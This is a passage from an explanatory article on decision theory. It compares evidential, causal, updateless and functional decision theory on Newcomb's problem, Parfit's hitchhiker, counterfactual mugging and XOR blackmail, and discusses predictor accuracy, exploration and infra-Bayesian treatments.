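# Updateless and evidential decision theory with imperfect predictors

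## Newcomb's problem, acts and policies

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it cannot be certain what each choice will bring. Under most theories, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. This makes no practical difference in everyday cases, but it matters when somebody has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction, because the choice is then evidence about something that has already happened.

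The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding K = $1,000 and an opaque box holding either M = $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the choice, put M in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts and treat each dollar as one unit of utility. In a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing (cited in Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*).

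Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so taking the clear box as well cannot change them and adds $1,000. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes CDT as a sum over hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the opaque box is full, which has probability p, and that it is empty. If M is $1,000,000 and K is $1,000, one-boxing has an expected value of pM and two-boxing has an expected value of pM + K, so two-boxing is better by K for any p.

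Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. Write a for an act, x for everything the agent has observed so far, o for an outcome and U(o) for its utility. An EDT agent picks the act with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The vertical bar means "given", so the formula takes the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs a and has observed x. With the 99% predictor, a one-boxer has a 0.99 chance of finding the million, and one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A two-boxer has a 0.01 chance of $1,001,000 and a 0.99 chance of $1,000, which comes to $11,000. The EDT agent takes one box. (For the first figure Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 in their EDT calculation, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same sum a little later.)

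An agent cannot condition on an event to which it gives probability zero, so an EDT agent already certain that it will two-box cannot calculate the expected utility of one-boxing. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the agent's model always give every act a nonzero probability.

### Acts after observing, policies before

Updateless decision theory (UDT) changes both the thing scored and the beliefs used to score it. A policy is a rule that gives an act, or a probability of each act, for every observation the agent might make. A UDT agent ranks policies by the beliefs it held before observing anything (its prior), finds the best one, and then does whatever that policy lays down for the observation it has actually made. Writing π for a policy, it picks the one with the highest value of

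EU(π) = Σ P(o ; π) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The observation x no longer appears. The semicolon is a placeholder, because we have not yet chosen what it means for an outcome to depend on a policy.

In the plain Newcomb problem, the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, so a policy is just an act and the two formulas can give the same figures. For them to differ, the agent has to learn something first. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent may look into the opaque box before deciding. Once an EDT agent has seen the contents, the prediction no longer affects the payoffs it expects. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is empty. The agent knows beforehand that it would take both after looking, so it prefers not to look. Now suppose that the agent ranks policies from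 the prior, and that the predictor is equally reliable whether or not the agent looks. "Look, then take one box whatever it shows" is worth $990,000, and "look, then take both" is worth $11,000. An agent who chooses by that ranking has no reason to avoid looking, but it has to leave the extra $1,000 even when it can see that the opaque box is full, or that it is empty.

UDT began with *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post by Dai (2009) on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S, perhaps in more than one place, such as in the agent and in a predictor's forecast. S works out what would follow from returning each possible output on input X, in every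 program that runs S or something logically equivalent to it. A component that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" assigns probabilities to the ways those programs might unfold, and S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The input X never changes how probable the programs are; it only determines which question S is answering. S can still respond to evidence. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. S must state the probability of red before each draw and is scored on the accuracy of its forecasts. After any sequence of draws, S's best output is the share of red among the remaining balls, which is the same answer an agent updating in the ordinary way would give.

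Dai's first version chose a single output for a single input. In a second post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (19 February 2010), he changed the algorithm to choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) explains the reason with a coin toss. Somebody tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The same person simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

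Suppose the agent believes that its simulated self will ask for $10 with probability q, regardless of what the agent itself asks for. Asking for $10 is then worth 10q dollars, and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − q). If q is above two-thirds, $10 looks better, and the simulated self, reasoning from the same prior, may well ask for $10 too. An agent that scores whole policies cannot make this mistake, because always asking for $20 pays $20, always asking for $10 pays $10, and either mixed policy pays nothing. McAllister (2011) formalizes the repaired procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible input-output mapping before it considers any input, then responds to each input with the output that the best mapping assigns to it.

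Choosing policies and ignoring observations are separate steps, and Dai's first version ignored observations without choosing policies. Everitt and colleagues show what happens when an agent chooses policies but still takes its observations into account. Their agent alternates between acting and observing, in a world whose hidden state contains information about the agent itself. They find two natural ways to extend EDT to such a sequence. An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence about the hidden state. A policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan for the future as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. The two coincide when only one step is left.

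In their example of how the two evidential agents differ, a parasite makes its hosts attracted to cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, which lowers its utility by 4 units, while the untreated disease lowers it by 10. Later the agent may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1 unit. Infected people are more likely to pet kittens. The policy-evidential agent notes at the outset that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count that future choice as evidence before it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. In their analysis, CDT has only one extension to sequences, because intervening on future acts gives no evidence about the hidden state.

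The policy-evidential agent scores policies, but it isn't a UDT agent because it still conditions on the history it has seen. An updateless agent has to score policies from the prior. Everitt and colleagues also require the policy-evidential agent's plan to still be the best one at every later point. This agent too avoids looking into the opaque box, and would take both boxes if it looked.

### Conditional probability or logical counterfactuals

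People who compare UDT with EDT usually have updating in mind, but the comparison often involves a second disagreement. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* (2026) separates the two. The first is about the standpoint from which the agent chooses. The second is about what the author calls the supposition rule, which determines what else an agent imagines being different when it imagines choosing differently. Two agents can share every belief about the predictor, including how it is built, and still use different supposition rules.

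The semicolon in UDT's formula can be read as the vertical bar of conditional probability. The agent then computes the probability of each outcome given that it follows π, just as an EDT agent does with an act. The result is policy-level EDT, also known as updateless EDT. The wiki entry presents UDT in this form and adds a remark by Nate Soares that Dai was hoping for a theory based on conditioning, with probabilities that cover uncertainty about logic as well as about the world. An agent needs such probabilities because it is a computation. Logic determines its output, but the agent does not know that output until it finishes deliberating.

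The other reading, logical UDT, uses logical counterfactuals. The agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output, and counts only the things that depend on that output. Its best-known relative is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares explain with two calculators. If both work properly and both add 6288 to 1048, both show 7336, though neither influences the other. Their colours would not depend on one another in this way, even if both calculators happened to be pink. A good predictor has likewise worked out the output of the agent's own decision procedure, so an agent that imagines a different output must also imagine a different prediction.

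Proponents of FDT formalize it with graphs from causal modelling, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever depends on it. Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly and recomputing only what lies downstream. A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged because the act and the prediction both stem from the agent's predisposition and neither is downstream of the other. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, and both the act and the prediction are downstream of that output. For the 99% predictor, the FDT agent calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same figures as under EDT. They argue that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence between choice and prediction but doesn't eliminate it.

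The parasite separates the two supposition rules. Take a single choice, whether to pet a kitten here and now. Petting is evidence of infection, so an EDT agent refrains. Nothing about the parasite depends on how the agent's decision procedure comes out, so an FDT agent pets the kitten, as does a CDT agent. (Yudkowsky and Soares work through the case under its older name, the smoking lesion, with a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Some defenders of EDT dispute that an EDT agent must refrain.)

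Crossing the two questions gives a grid.

| | Dependence by conditional probability | Dependence by logical counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, scored after observing | EDT | Timeless decision theory |
| Policies, scored before observing | Policy-level EDT | Logical UDT, FDT |

Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, and its slow publication was one of Dai's reasons for writing his 2009 post. FDT belongs in the bottom row even though the formula in the 2017 paper ranges over single acts. The agent in that formula uses its observation only to pick out which output of its decision function to vary, much as in Dai's first version of UDT, and does not condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they prefer to choose among policies, and that the difference affects none of the cases they discuss.

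The approach in the right-hand column is less developed. A deterministic procedure has only one possible output, so supposing that it had returned something else is supposing a logical impossibility, and there is no generally accepted method for reasoning from one. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph of dependencies as given and call the discovery of such graphs perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same gap as an objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The approach in the left-hand column has difficulty with an agent that can foresee its own output, because the earlier proviso about zero probabilities applies.

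### Hit rates, false alarms and the gap

An agent needs two numbers to describe a predictor, not just an overall accuracy such as 99%. Both refer to the rewarded choice, which is the choice the predictor rewards agents for being expected to make. In Newcomb's problem, this is taking one box. The hit rate, h, is the chance that the predictor expects the rewarded choice from an agent who would make it, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it expects that choice from an agent who would not. The definitions use "would" because the prediction may concern a situation that never arises, such as standing in front of a full open box, and the predictor has to classify even agents who never get there.

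A perfect predictor has h = 1 and f = 0, so every one-boxer finds the million and no two-boxer does. In general, the gap h − f measures how much more often one-boxers find the million than two-boxers do. If the predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of agent, then h = R and f = 1 − R, where the accuracy R is the chance of a correct prediction, and the gap is 2R − 1. Yudkowsky and Soares use such a predictor, with R = 0.99.

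Many predictors are not. The last column of the table below gives the share of correct forecasts in a population where 90% of people take one box. The credulous predictor is an invented example.

| Predictor | h | f | Gap | R | Right when 90% take one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 99% accurate with everyone | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Credulous | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | none | 89.5% |
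| Always expects one-boxing | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | 90% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

The predictor that always expects one-boxing has a slightly better record than the credulous one, but it gives the agent no reason to take one box, because it fills the box for everybody. The credulous predictor does treat one-boxers and two-boxers differently. The agent's decision depends on the size of that difference, but a track record mixes the predictor's skill with the habits of the people it has met.

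Dai's 2009 post already contains the idea but doesn't name it. In one of its examples, a predictor asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands on one side. If the coin lands on the other side, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100. The agent's algorithm inspects the predictor to see how accurate it is. Handing over the $100 is better only if choosing to do so makes the favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. The required increase depends on the stakes, and Everitt and colleagues point out that when the stakes are high, the predictor need not be much better than random.

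Because h and f are defined here as conditional probabilities, an EDT agent can put them straight into its formula, provided it knows nothing else about itself that bears on the prediction. For a logical UDT agent, the gap between h and f matters only to the extent that the prediction depends on what the agent's decision procedure returns. A predictor may have the same h and f because of some other trait of the agent that merely correlates with its choice, in which case the UDT agent has no reason to take one box.

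## Where the two theories agree and disagree when the predictor is perfect

In the standard Newcomb problem, an EDT agent and a policy-level EDT agent do the same calculation. The agent sees nothing relevant before its one choice, so conditioning on the act is the same as conditioning on the policy. With hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, both agents calculate

EU(one box) = h · M

EU(both boxes) = f · M + K.

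If the predictor is perfect, the expected value is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so each agent takes one box. If the predictor tosses a fair coin, the expected values are $500,000 and $501,000, so each agent takes both boxes. The agents also agree at every accuracy in between, because they use the same formula.

The agreement between the two theories assumes deterministic policies. Suppose the predictor knows the agent's probability of taking one box and fills the opaque box whenever that probability is above one half. The policy "take one box with probability 0.51" is worth $1,000,490, which is more than either deterministic policy, and it corresponds to neither of the two acts, taking one box or taking both.

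An EDT agent and a policy-level agent can also part ways when they observe something before choosing.

### Four cases in which the agent sees something first

Both boxes are transparent in the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2006 version by Gary Drescher. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The prediction concerns only that situation, so an agent that finds the second box empty can take the $1,000 without penalty.

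An EDT agent that sees two full boxes takes both, as it would if it looked into an opaque box and found it full. A policy-level agent compares what the two policies were worth before it saw anything. If its policy is to take one box when both are full, a perfect predictor fills the second box and the agent gets $1,000,000. If its policy is to take both, the predictor leaves the second box empty and the agent gets $1,000. So it takes only the second box, even though it can see $1,000 in the first.

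Yudkowsky and Soares report that most people think taking both boxes is rational in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Some one-boxers disagree, but not for an EDT agent's reasons. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed after some discussion that their reasoning also favoured one box in the transparent version. Their argument was about committing to one-boxing, which is closer to choosing a policy than to choosing the act that would be the best news.

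In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but is extremely good at detecting lies. Being left in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, an EDT agent compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. If it can foresee this in the desert, it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it there. A policy-level agent facing a perfect driver pays, because a policy of paying costs it $1,000, while a policy of refusing gets it left in the desert.

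Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hitchhiker problem is the transparent Newcomb problem in different words. In both, somebody provides a benefit worth a million dollars if they predict that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver in the first problem and take both boxes in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing causes this difference, since death is vivid in one story and money left in a box is vivid in the other. They put little trust in intuitions that shift with the framing. They also mention that the hitchhiker has a moral reason to pay, because refusing means betraying someone who saved your life. A person who pays for that reason isn't committed to leaving money in a box, so the popularity of paying the driver is weak evidence for one-boxing.

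*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case with the same payoffs as the coin toss in Dai's post. It involves Omega, the name LessWrong writers use for a completely reliable predictor. If a fair coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, when the agent can no longer gain anything.

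Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After tails, paying only loses $100. So, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an EDT agent refuses and a UDT agent pays. Nesov rules out some easier reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, and the coin is deterministic, so there is no other branch of the universe in which the agent is rich. An agent that knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, but this agent had no such chance.

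Whether paying is better than refusing depends on the agent's prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gave probability p to meeting this second being and 1 − p to meeting Omega, then paying was worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing was worth $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An EDT agent that has met Omega and seen tails refuses whatever p is. Defenders of paying answer that an agent has no reason to think the second being likely, and that nobody who has met Omega should treat the two as equally real. The second point is awkward for a strict UDT agent, because meeting Omega is an observation and the agent should use only the prior probability of each meeting.

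In a symmetrical version of the case, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and an agent that always refuses gains nothing. This version doesn't separate the two theories so clearly, though it seems to be a strong argument for paying. An EDT agent will also pay if it takes its choice after tails as evidence of what it would have done after heads. Asking for different amounts on the two results, such as $100 and $200, weakens that evidence, because an agent could then have a reason to pay in one case and refuse in the other.

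In the three cases so far, the policy-level agent gives up money that the EDT agent keeps. XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, reverses this. The agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter if the rumour is false and the agent would pay, or if the rumour is true and the agent would not. ("XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true, in this case "the house has termites" and "the agent would pay".) The agent receives the letter, which explains all this.

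An EDT agent conditions on having received the letter. If it pays, the house must be sound, and it loses only $1,000. If it refuses, the house must have termites, and it loses $1,000,000. So it pays. But the agent's policy affects whether a letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. A policy of refusing has an expected loss of p × $1,000,000. A policy of paying adds (1 − p) × $1,000 to that loss, because the agent receives a letter and pays whenever the house is sound. Refusing is therefore the better policy for every p below 1.

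The table gives the figures for a perfect predictor. The EDT column lists what the agent compares after its observation, and the policy-level column lists what it compares beforehand. EDT's verdicts in the transparent Newcomb problem and the hitchhiker are subject to a qualification, discussed below.

| Case | Observation | EDT | Policy-level EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | Both boxes are full | Takes both ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) | Takes one ($1,000,000 against $1,000) |
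| Parfit's hitchhiker | Arrival in the city | Refuses to pay ($0 against −$1,000) | Pays (−$1,000 against −$1,000,000) |
| Counterfactual mugging | Tails, and a request for $100 | Refuses to pay ($0 against −$100) | Pays ($4,950 against $0) |
| XOR blackmail | The letter arrives | Pays (−$1,000 against −$1,000,000) | Refuses to pay (better by $1,000 × (1 − p)) |

Logical UDT agents make the same choices as policy-level EDT agents in all four cases, as long as the predictor's forecast depends on their decision procedure. CDT agents choose as EDT agents do in the first three cases and as UDT agents do in XOR blackmail, since paying has no effect on termites. Some defences of EDT rely on the agent knowing its own inclinations so well that its act gives it no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such self-knowledge does not help in XOR blackmail. An EDT agent that fully expects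 to pay still prefers paying, because refusing would imply that there are termites.

For some time, Abram Demski considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* he observes that an EDT agent that chooses its policy at the start also refuses to pay, so the case is as much an argument against updating as against using conditional probabilities.

Demski then looks for a case that choosing policies would not fix. Half of a population of robots enjoy smoking and half do not. A hunter has a list of the robots that enjoy it and destroys them whether or not they smoke. The robots can calculate with their own preferences, but their only beliefs about what those preferences are come from observing their own acts. For a robot that enjoys smoking, the pleasure has a value of 10 and destruction has a value of -100. Smoking is evidence of being on the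 list, so EDT robots that enjoy smoking smoke only slightly more often than the rate at which they try acts at random (1.5 times as often, by one commenter's calculation). Choosing a policy earlier doesn't help, because there is no earlier point at which the robot knew less and smoking would have looked harmless. A CDT robot that enjoys smoking smokes. Demski concedes that these robots are badly designed, and another commenter built a reversed case with the same kind of robot in which CDT seems to do worse. The example does show that policy-level EDT still relies on correlations as EDT does, even though it avoids the mistake with the letter.

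### When one of the acts has probability zero

In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks both payers and refusers for $100 when the coin lands tails. In XOR blackmail, the letter goes to payers whose houses have no termites and to refusers whose houses do. An EDT agent can therefore evaluate both paying and refusing even if the predictor is perfect, and it disagrees with the policy-level agent about which to do.

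The transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are harder to handle. A perfect predictor never shows two full boxes to an agent that would take both, so the combination "the boxes are full and I take both" has probability zero. To value taking both, an EDT agent needs

P(o | take both, full) = P(o and take both and full) / P(take both and full),

and the denominator is zero. The same happens to the hitchhiker, because no one who would refuse to pay ever reaches the city. In the previous section, an EDT agent lost the ability to evaluate an act by being certain about its own behaviour. Here the description of the problem is enough. Everitt and colleagues' remedy of giving every act a nonzero probability isn't available, because an agent that believes the predictor is perfect, and sees a full box, is bound to conclude that it will take only one.

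Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the convention that an EDT agent does not consider acts of probability zero. If the predictor is strictly perfect, their EDT agent has only one act left to consider, which is taking one box. This is also the updateless choice, but the EDT agent makes it without comparing it to any alternative.

Their example of mechanical blackmail shows how poor this default is. A blackmailer has a program that will publish something damaging unless the agent pays her $1,000. Publication would cost the agent and the blackmailer $1,000,000 each. She is a perfect predictor and starts the program only if she expects to be paid. For a policy-level agent, refusing is the better policy, because she never blackmails agents that refuse. Being blackmailed and refusing therefore has probability zero, so under the same convention, an EDT agent that has been blackmailed can only consider paying,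 and pays.

A small chance of error brings the missing value back. Let ε be the probability that the predictor is wrong about either kind of agent, and let t be the agent's prior probability that it is the kind that would take both. Before it looks, the chance that it will see two full boxes and take both is tε. In every such case it receives $1,001,000, so the expected utility of taking both, given full boxes, is

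(tε × $1,001,000) / tε = $1,001,000.

The error rate cancels out of an EDT agent's calculation once it sees two full boxes, so it reaches the same answer whether the predictor errs once in a hundred cases or once in a million. For the policy-level agent, one-boxing is worth (1 − ε)M + εK and taking both is worth εM + K. The εK term comes from the $1,000 the one-boxing agent collects if the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty.

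| Error rate ε | EDT, boxes full: one box | EDT, boxes full: both | Policy of taking one | Policy of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $999,900.10 | $1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | about $999,999 | $1,001 |
| 0 | $1,000,000 | undefined | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

As the error rate falls, the two policies approach the values they have with a perfect predictor. The EDT agent's preference for both boxes stays at $1,000 until the error rate reaches zero, where the comparison disappears. Likewise, an EDT hitchhiker in the city refuses to pay whether the driver misjudges one passenger in a hundred or one in a billion. Anyone who meets a very good predictor rather than a logically perfect one should therefore expect EDT and UDT to disagree about both cases. (UDT's verdict does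 depend on the predictor being accurate enough for the stakes.)

### Exploration and learning

One proposal has the agent try each act at random with some small probability, so that no act has probability zero. Engineers use this kind of random exploration so that learning systems gather evidence about actions they would otherwise rarely try. Demski examines the proposal in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. He no longer endorses the post's general direction, but he stands by most of its observations.

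A perfect predictor also predicts the agent's exploration. In Demski's version of the transparent Newcomb problem, Omega runs a perfect simulation of the agent in front of two full boxes, and presents the real agent with two full boxes only if the simulated agent took just one. If exploration would make the agent take both boxes, the simulated agent takes both too, and the real agent finds the large box empty. Exploration can therefore lead the real agent to take both boxes, but never when the large box is full.

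In another form of exploration, the agent follows a rule that if it is more than 1 − ε confident that it will perform some act, it must do something else. When it sees a full box, it is certain that it will take only that box, because Omega is perfect. The rule then requires it to take both. Omega foresees this and doesn't fill the box, so the agent loses nearly the whole prize because of a rule meant to keep its options open.

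Demski then asks what an agent would learn by playing repeatedly. His agent uses a logical inductor, a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them by letting many programs, called traders, bet against one another. The agent sees a full box only when it goes on to take one box, so over many rounds its confidence that it takes one box on seeing a full one must approach 100%. It never observes the result of taking both boxes after seeing a full one, so its belief about what it would gain by doing so can be anything.

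This leaves the agent open to manipulation by its designer. If Demski gives a great deal of initial wealth to a trader that bets on taking both boxes being catastrophic, the agent takes one box and grows rich. If he gives the wealth to a trader that bets on taking both being wonderful, the agent is disposed to take both, and Omega leaves the large box empty. The only exceptions are rounds in which exploration will make it take one box. No observation corrects either agent. The second is also almost certain that it takes one box whenever it sees a full one, because on the rare occasions when it does see one, it does. (Demski assumes that exploration follows a pseudorandom sequence, which Omega can compute.)

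If Omega could not foresee the exploration, the agent would sometimes take both boxes when both are full and learn that this pays $1,001,000. This would be good evidence for taking both, which is the EDT choice. If Omega can foresee the exploration, the agent never observes this case.

Demski thinks the agent could get the right information another way, by running its own decision procedure on the input "both boxes are full" and checking the output, even in rounds when the real box is empty. It could also notice that it finds an empty box in rounds when the output is "take both". From these two observations it would learn that being disposed to take both goes with being poor. Demski had not managed to combine them into a working learning algorithm. Such an agent would estimate the chance of a full box given its response to a full box. A policy-level agent uses the same quantity, so his proposal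 would fix the learner by making it less like an EDT agent.

He also considers letting the agent doubt whether it is real or part of Omega's simulation. Seeing a full box then no longer determines what the agent will do. This reply needs separate treatment because it changes the verdict at every error rate.

### Predicting the response to an input

A perfect predictor also faces a logical problem. Before offering a lift, the driver has to work out what the hitchhiker would do in the city. If the hitchhiker never pays, their being in the city contradicts the assumption that the driver is a perfect predictor. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the driver could prove both that this hitchhiker would pay and that they wouldn't. Chris Leong discusses this problem in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*.

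Leong first considers allowing a tiny error. Suppose that somebody draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver gives everybody a lift if the number is 1 and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if the number is 120, we can coherently ask what the non-payer would have done in the city if it had been 1. Leong does not think this is a full answer, because an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from one that errs very rarely. The calculation for EDT partly supports his worry, since an EDT hitchhiker has a definite reason to refuse to pay at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 but has nothing to compare when the error rate is zero.

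Another idea is that the driver predicts whether placing the hitchhiker in the city would be logically coherent. Leong objects that it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to commit to an act in an impossible situation. All contradictory situations also appear to be equivalent, so a commitment about one would seem to be a commitment about all.

Leong's solution separates the situation from the information the agent receives about it. An agent's decision algorithm takes an input and returns an act, whether or not the input is true. Leong models the hitchhiker problem with three states of the world: in the desert at the start, in the city afterwards, and still in the desert afterwards. Each state has a sequence of observations, each sequence produces a label, and the decision algorithm acts on the label. To find out what the non-payer "would do in the city", the driver takes the observations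 that a paying hitchhiker could have there, feeds them to the non-payer's algorithm, and gets the output "don't pay". The driver can do this without supposing that the non-payer is in the city.

This solves the driver's problem. It makes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate meaningful even when the false-alarm rate is zero, because both describe predicted responses to an input. It also explains what a UDT agent is choosing when its policy covers an observation it will never make. Leong noticed after writing the post that UDT already does something very similar, since a UDT agent assigns outputs to inputs without assuming that the inputs are true.

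The EDT agent's problem remains. It conditions on being in the city as a fact about the world, and with a perfect driver, the probability of being there and refusing to pay is zero. If it treated its observations only as an input it might have been given, it would no longer condition on them in the way that defines EDT.

### Pseudocausality and a little noise

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, modifies Bayesian decision theory to handle two problems, which the podcast AXRP (2021) describes in its introduction to an interview with Kosoy. The real environment may lie outside everything the agent can consider. It may also be able to simulate the agent, and treat it better or worse now because of what the agent would do later.

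An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns one probability to each possible course of events. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set of such probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy whose expected utility is highest in the worst member of the set. In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, Appel and Kosoy represent a predictor as a set of environments, one for each possible prediction, with the prediction fixed in advance. An agent that acts contrary to the prediction receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, so an environment in which the agent has any chance of proving the prediction wrong can never be the worst one. The agent therefore plans as though the prediction will be right, without assuming that its act influences the prediction.

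In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent whose policy is to pay receives Nirvana half the time in the environment where Omega has predicted refusal, because it pays when the coin lands tails. Its worst environment is therefore the one where Omega has predicted payment, which is worth $4,950. By the same reasoning, the worst environment for a policy of refusing is the one where Omega has predicted refusal, which is worth nothing, so the agent chooses to pay.

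The method fails in the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. Suppose the agent's policy is to take one box if it sees that both are full. In the environment where the predictor has wrongly forecast two-boxing, the second box is empty. The agent never sees two full boxes, so it never proves the forecast wrong, and it leaves with $1,000, its worst case. The policy of taking both boxes has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer taking one.

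Appel and Kosoy call problems that avoid this trap "pseudocausal". Informally, a problem is pseudocausal if an agent the predictor is wrong about has some chance of reaching a situation where it can show the mistake. Newcomb's original problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail are all pseudocausal. The transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor is not. By the same test, neither is Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver, because an agent who would have paid dies in the desert if the driver wrongly distrusts it.

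They trace the difference to what the agent is trying to bring about. Perfect predictors cause no difficulty when the agent makes a bad situation worse so that it will never arise. In mechanical blackmail, for example, an agent wrongly expected to pay receives the threat and can prove the prediction wrong by refusing. The difficulty comes when the agent makes a good situation worse so that it can arise at all, as when it leaves $1,000 in a full box or pays the driver. A mistaken prediction then keeps the agent out of the only situation where it could have shown what it would do.

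The difficulty disappears if the predictor sometimes errs. Suppose it errs 1% of the time, so that an agent expected to take both boxes finds the second one full in one case out of a hundred. If the agent's policy is to take one box, it now has a 1% chance of refuting the forecast, and 1% of an infinite reward is infinite, so the environment with the mistaken forecast is no longer the worst case. The worst case is now worth $990,010 for a policy of taking one box and $11,000 for a policy of taking both, the same as for the policy-level agent. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore takes one box at any nonzero error rate for which the updateless calculation favours it, whereas an EDT agent that sees full boxes takes both at every nonzero rate.

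Appel and Kosoy prefer, on mathematical grounds, a version in which Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward forever. Because this reward is finite, it cannot always rule out mistaken predictions when the agent's chance of refuting them is tiny or far in the future. If Nirvana were worth $10 million in the 1% example, the environment with the mistaken forecast would be worth 0.01 × $10,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $100,990 to a one-boxer. That is less than $990,010, so this environment would again be the worst case. The agent would still prefer one box to two, but it would greatly underestimate the value of one-boxing, and the estimated advantage over two-boxing would shrink along with the error rate.

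The framework can also represent a strictly perfect predictor with a further assumption. Appel and Kosoy either let the set of distributions depend directly on the agent's policy, or give the impossible refutations a nonzero probability smaller than any positive real number. They prove that an agent with a single hypothesis about how the environment depends on its policy then chooses the same policy as a UDT agent. If it has several hypotheses, it chooses the policy with the best worst case. The agent can update on what it observes and still follow its policy, because the updating rule accounts for how well the policy does in situations that did not occur.

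Appel and Kosoy describe their treatment of these problems as cheating in one respect, because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis about the predictor. They are more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior could learn that hypothesis by facing the problem repeatedly. They also require the agent to know what it would do in every situation it hasn't reached, and they say real agents don't meet this standard.

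## How accurate the predictor must be

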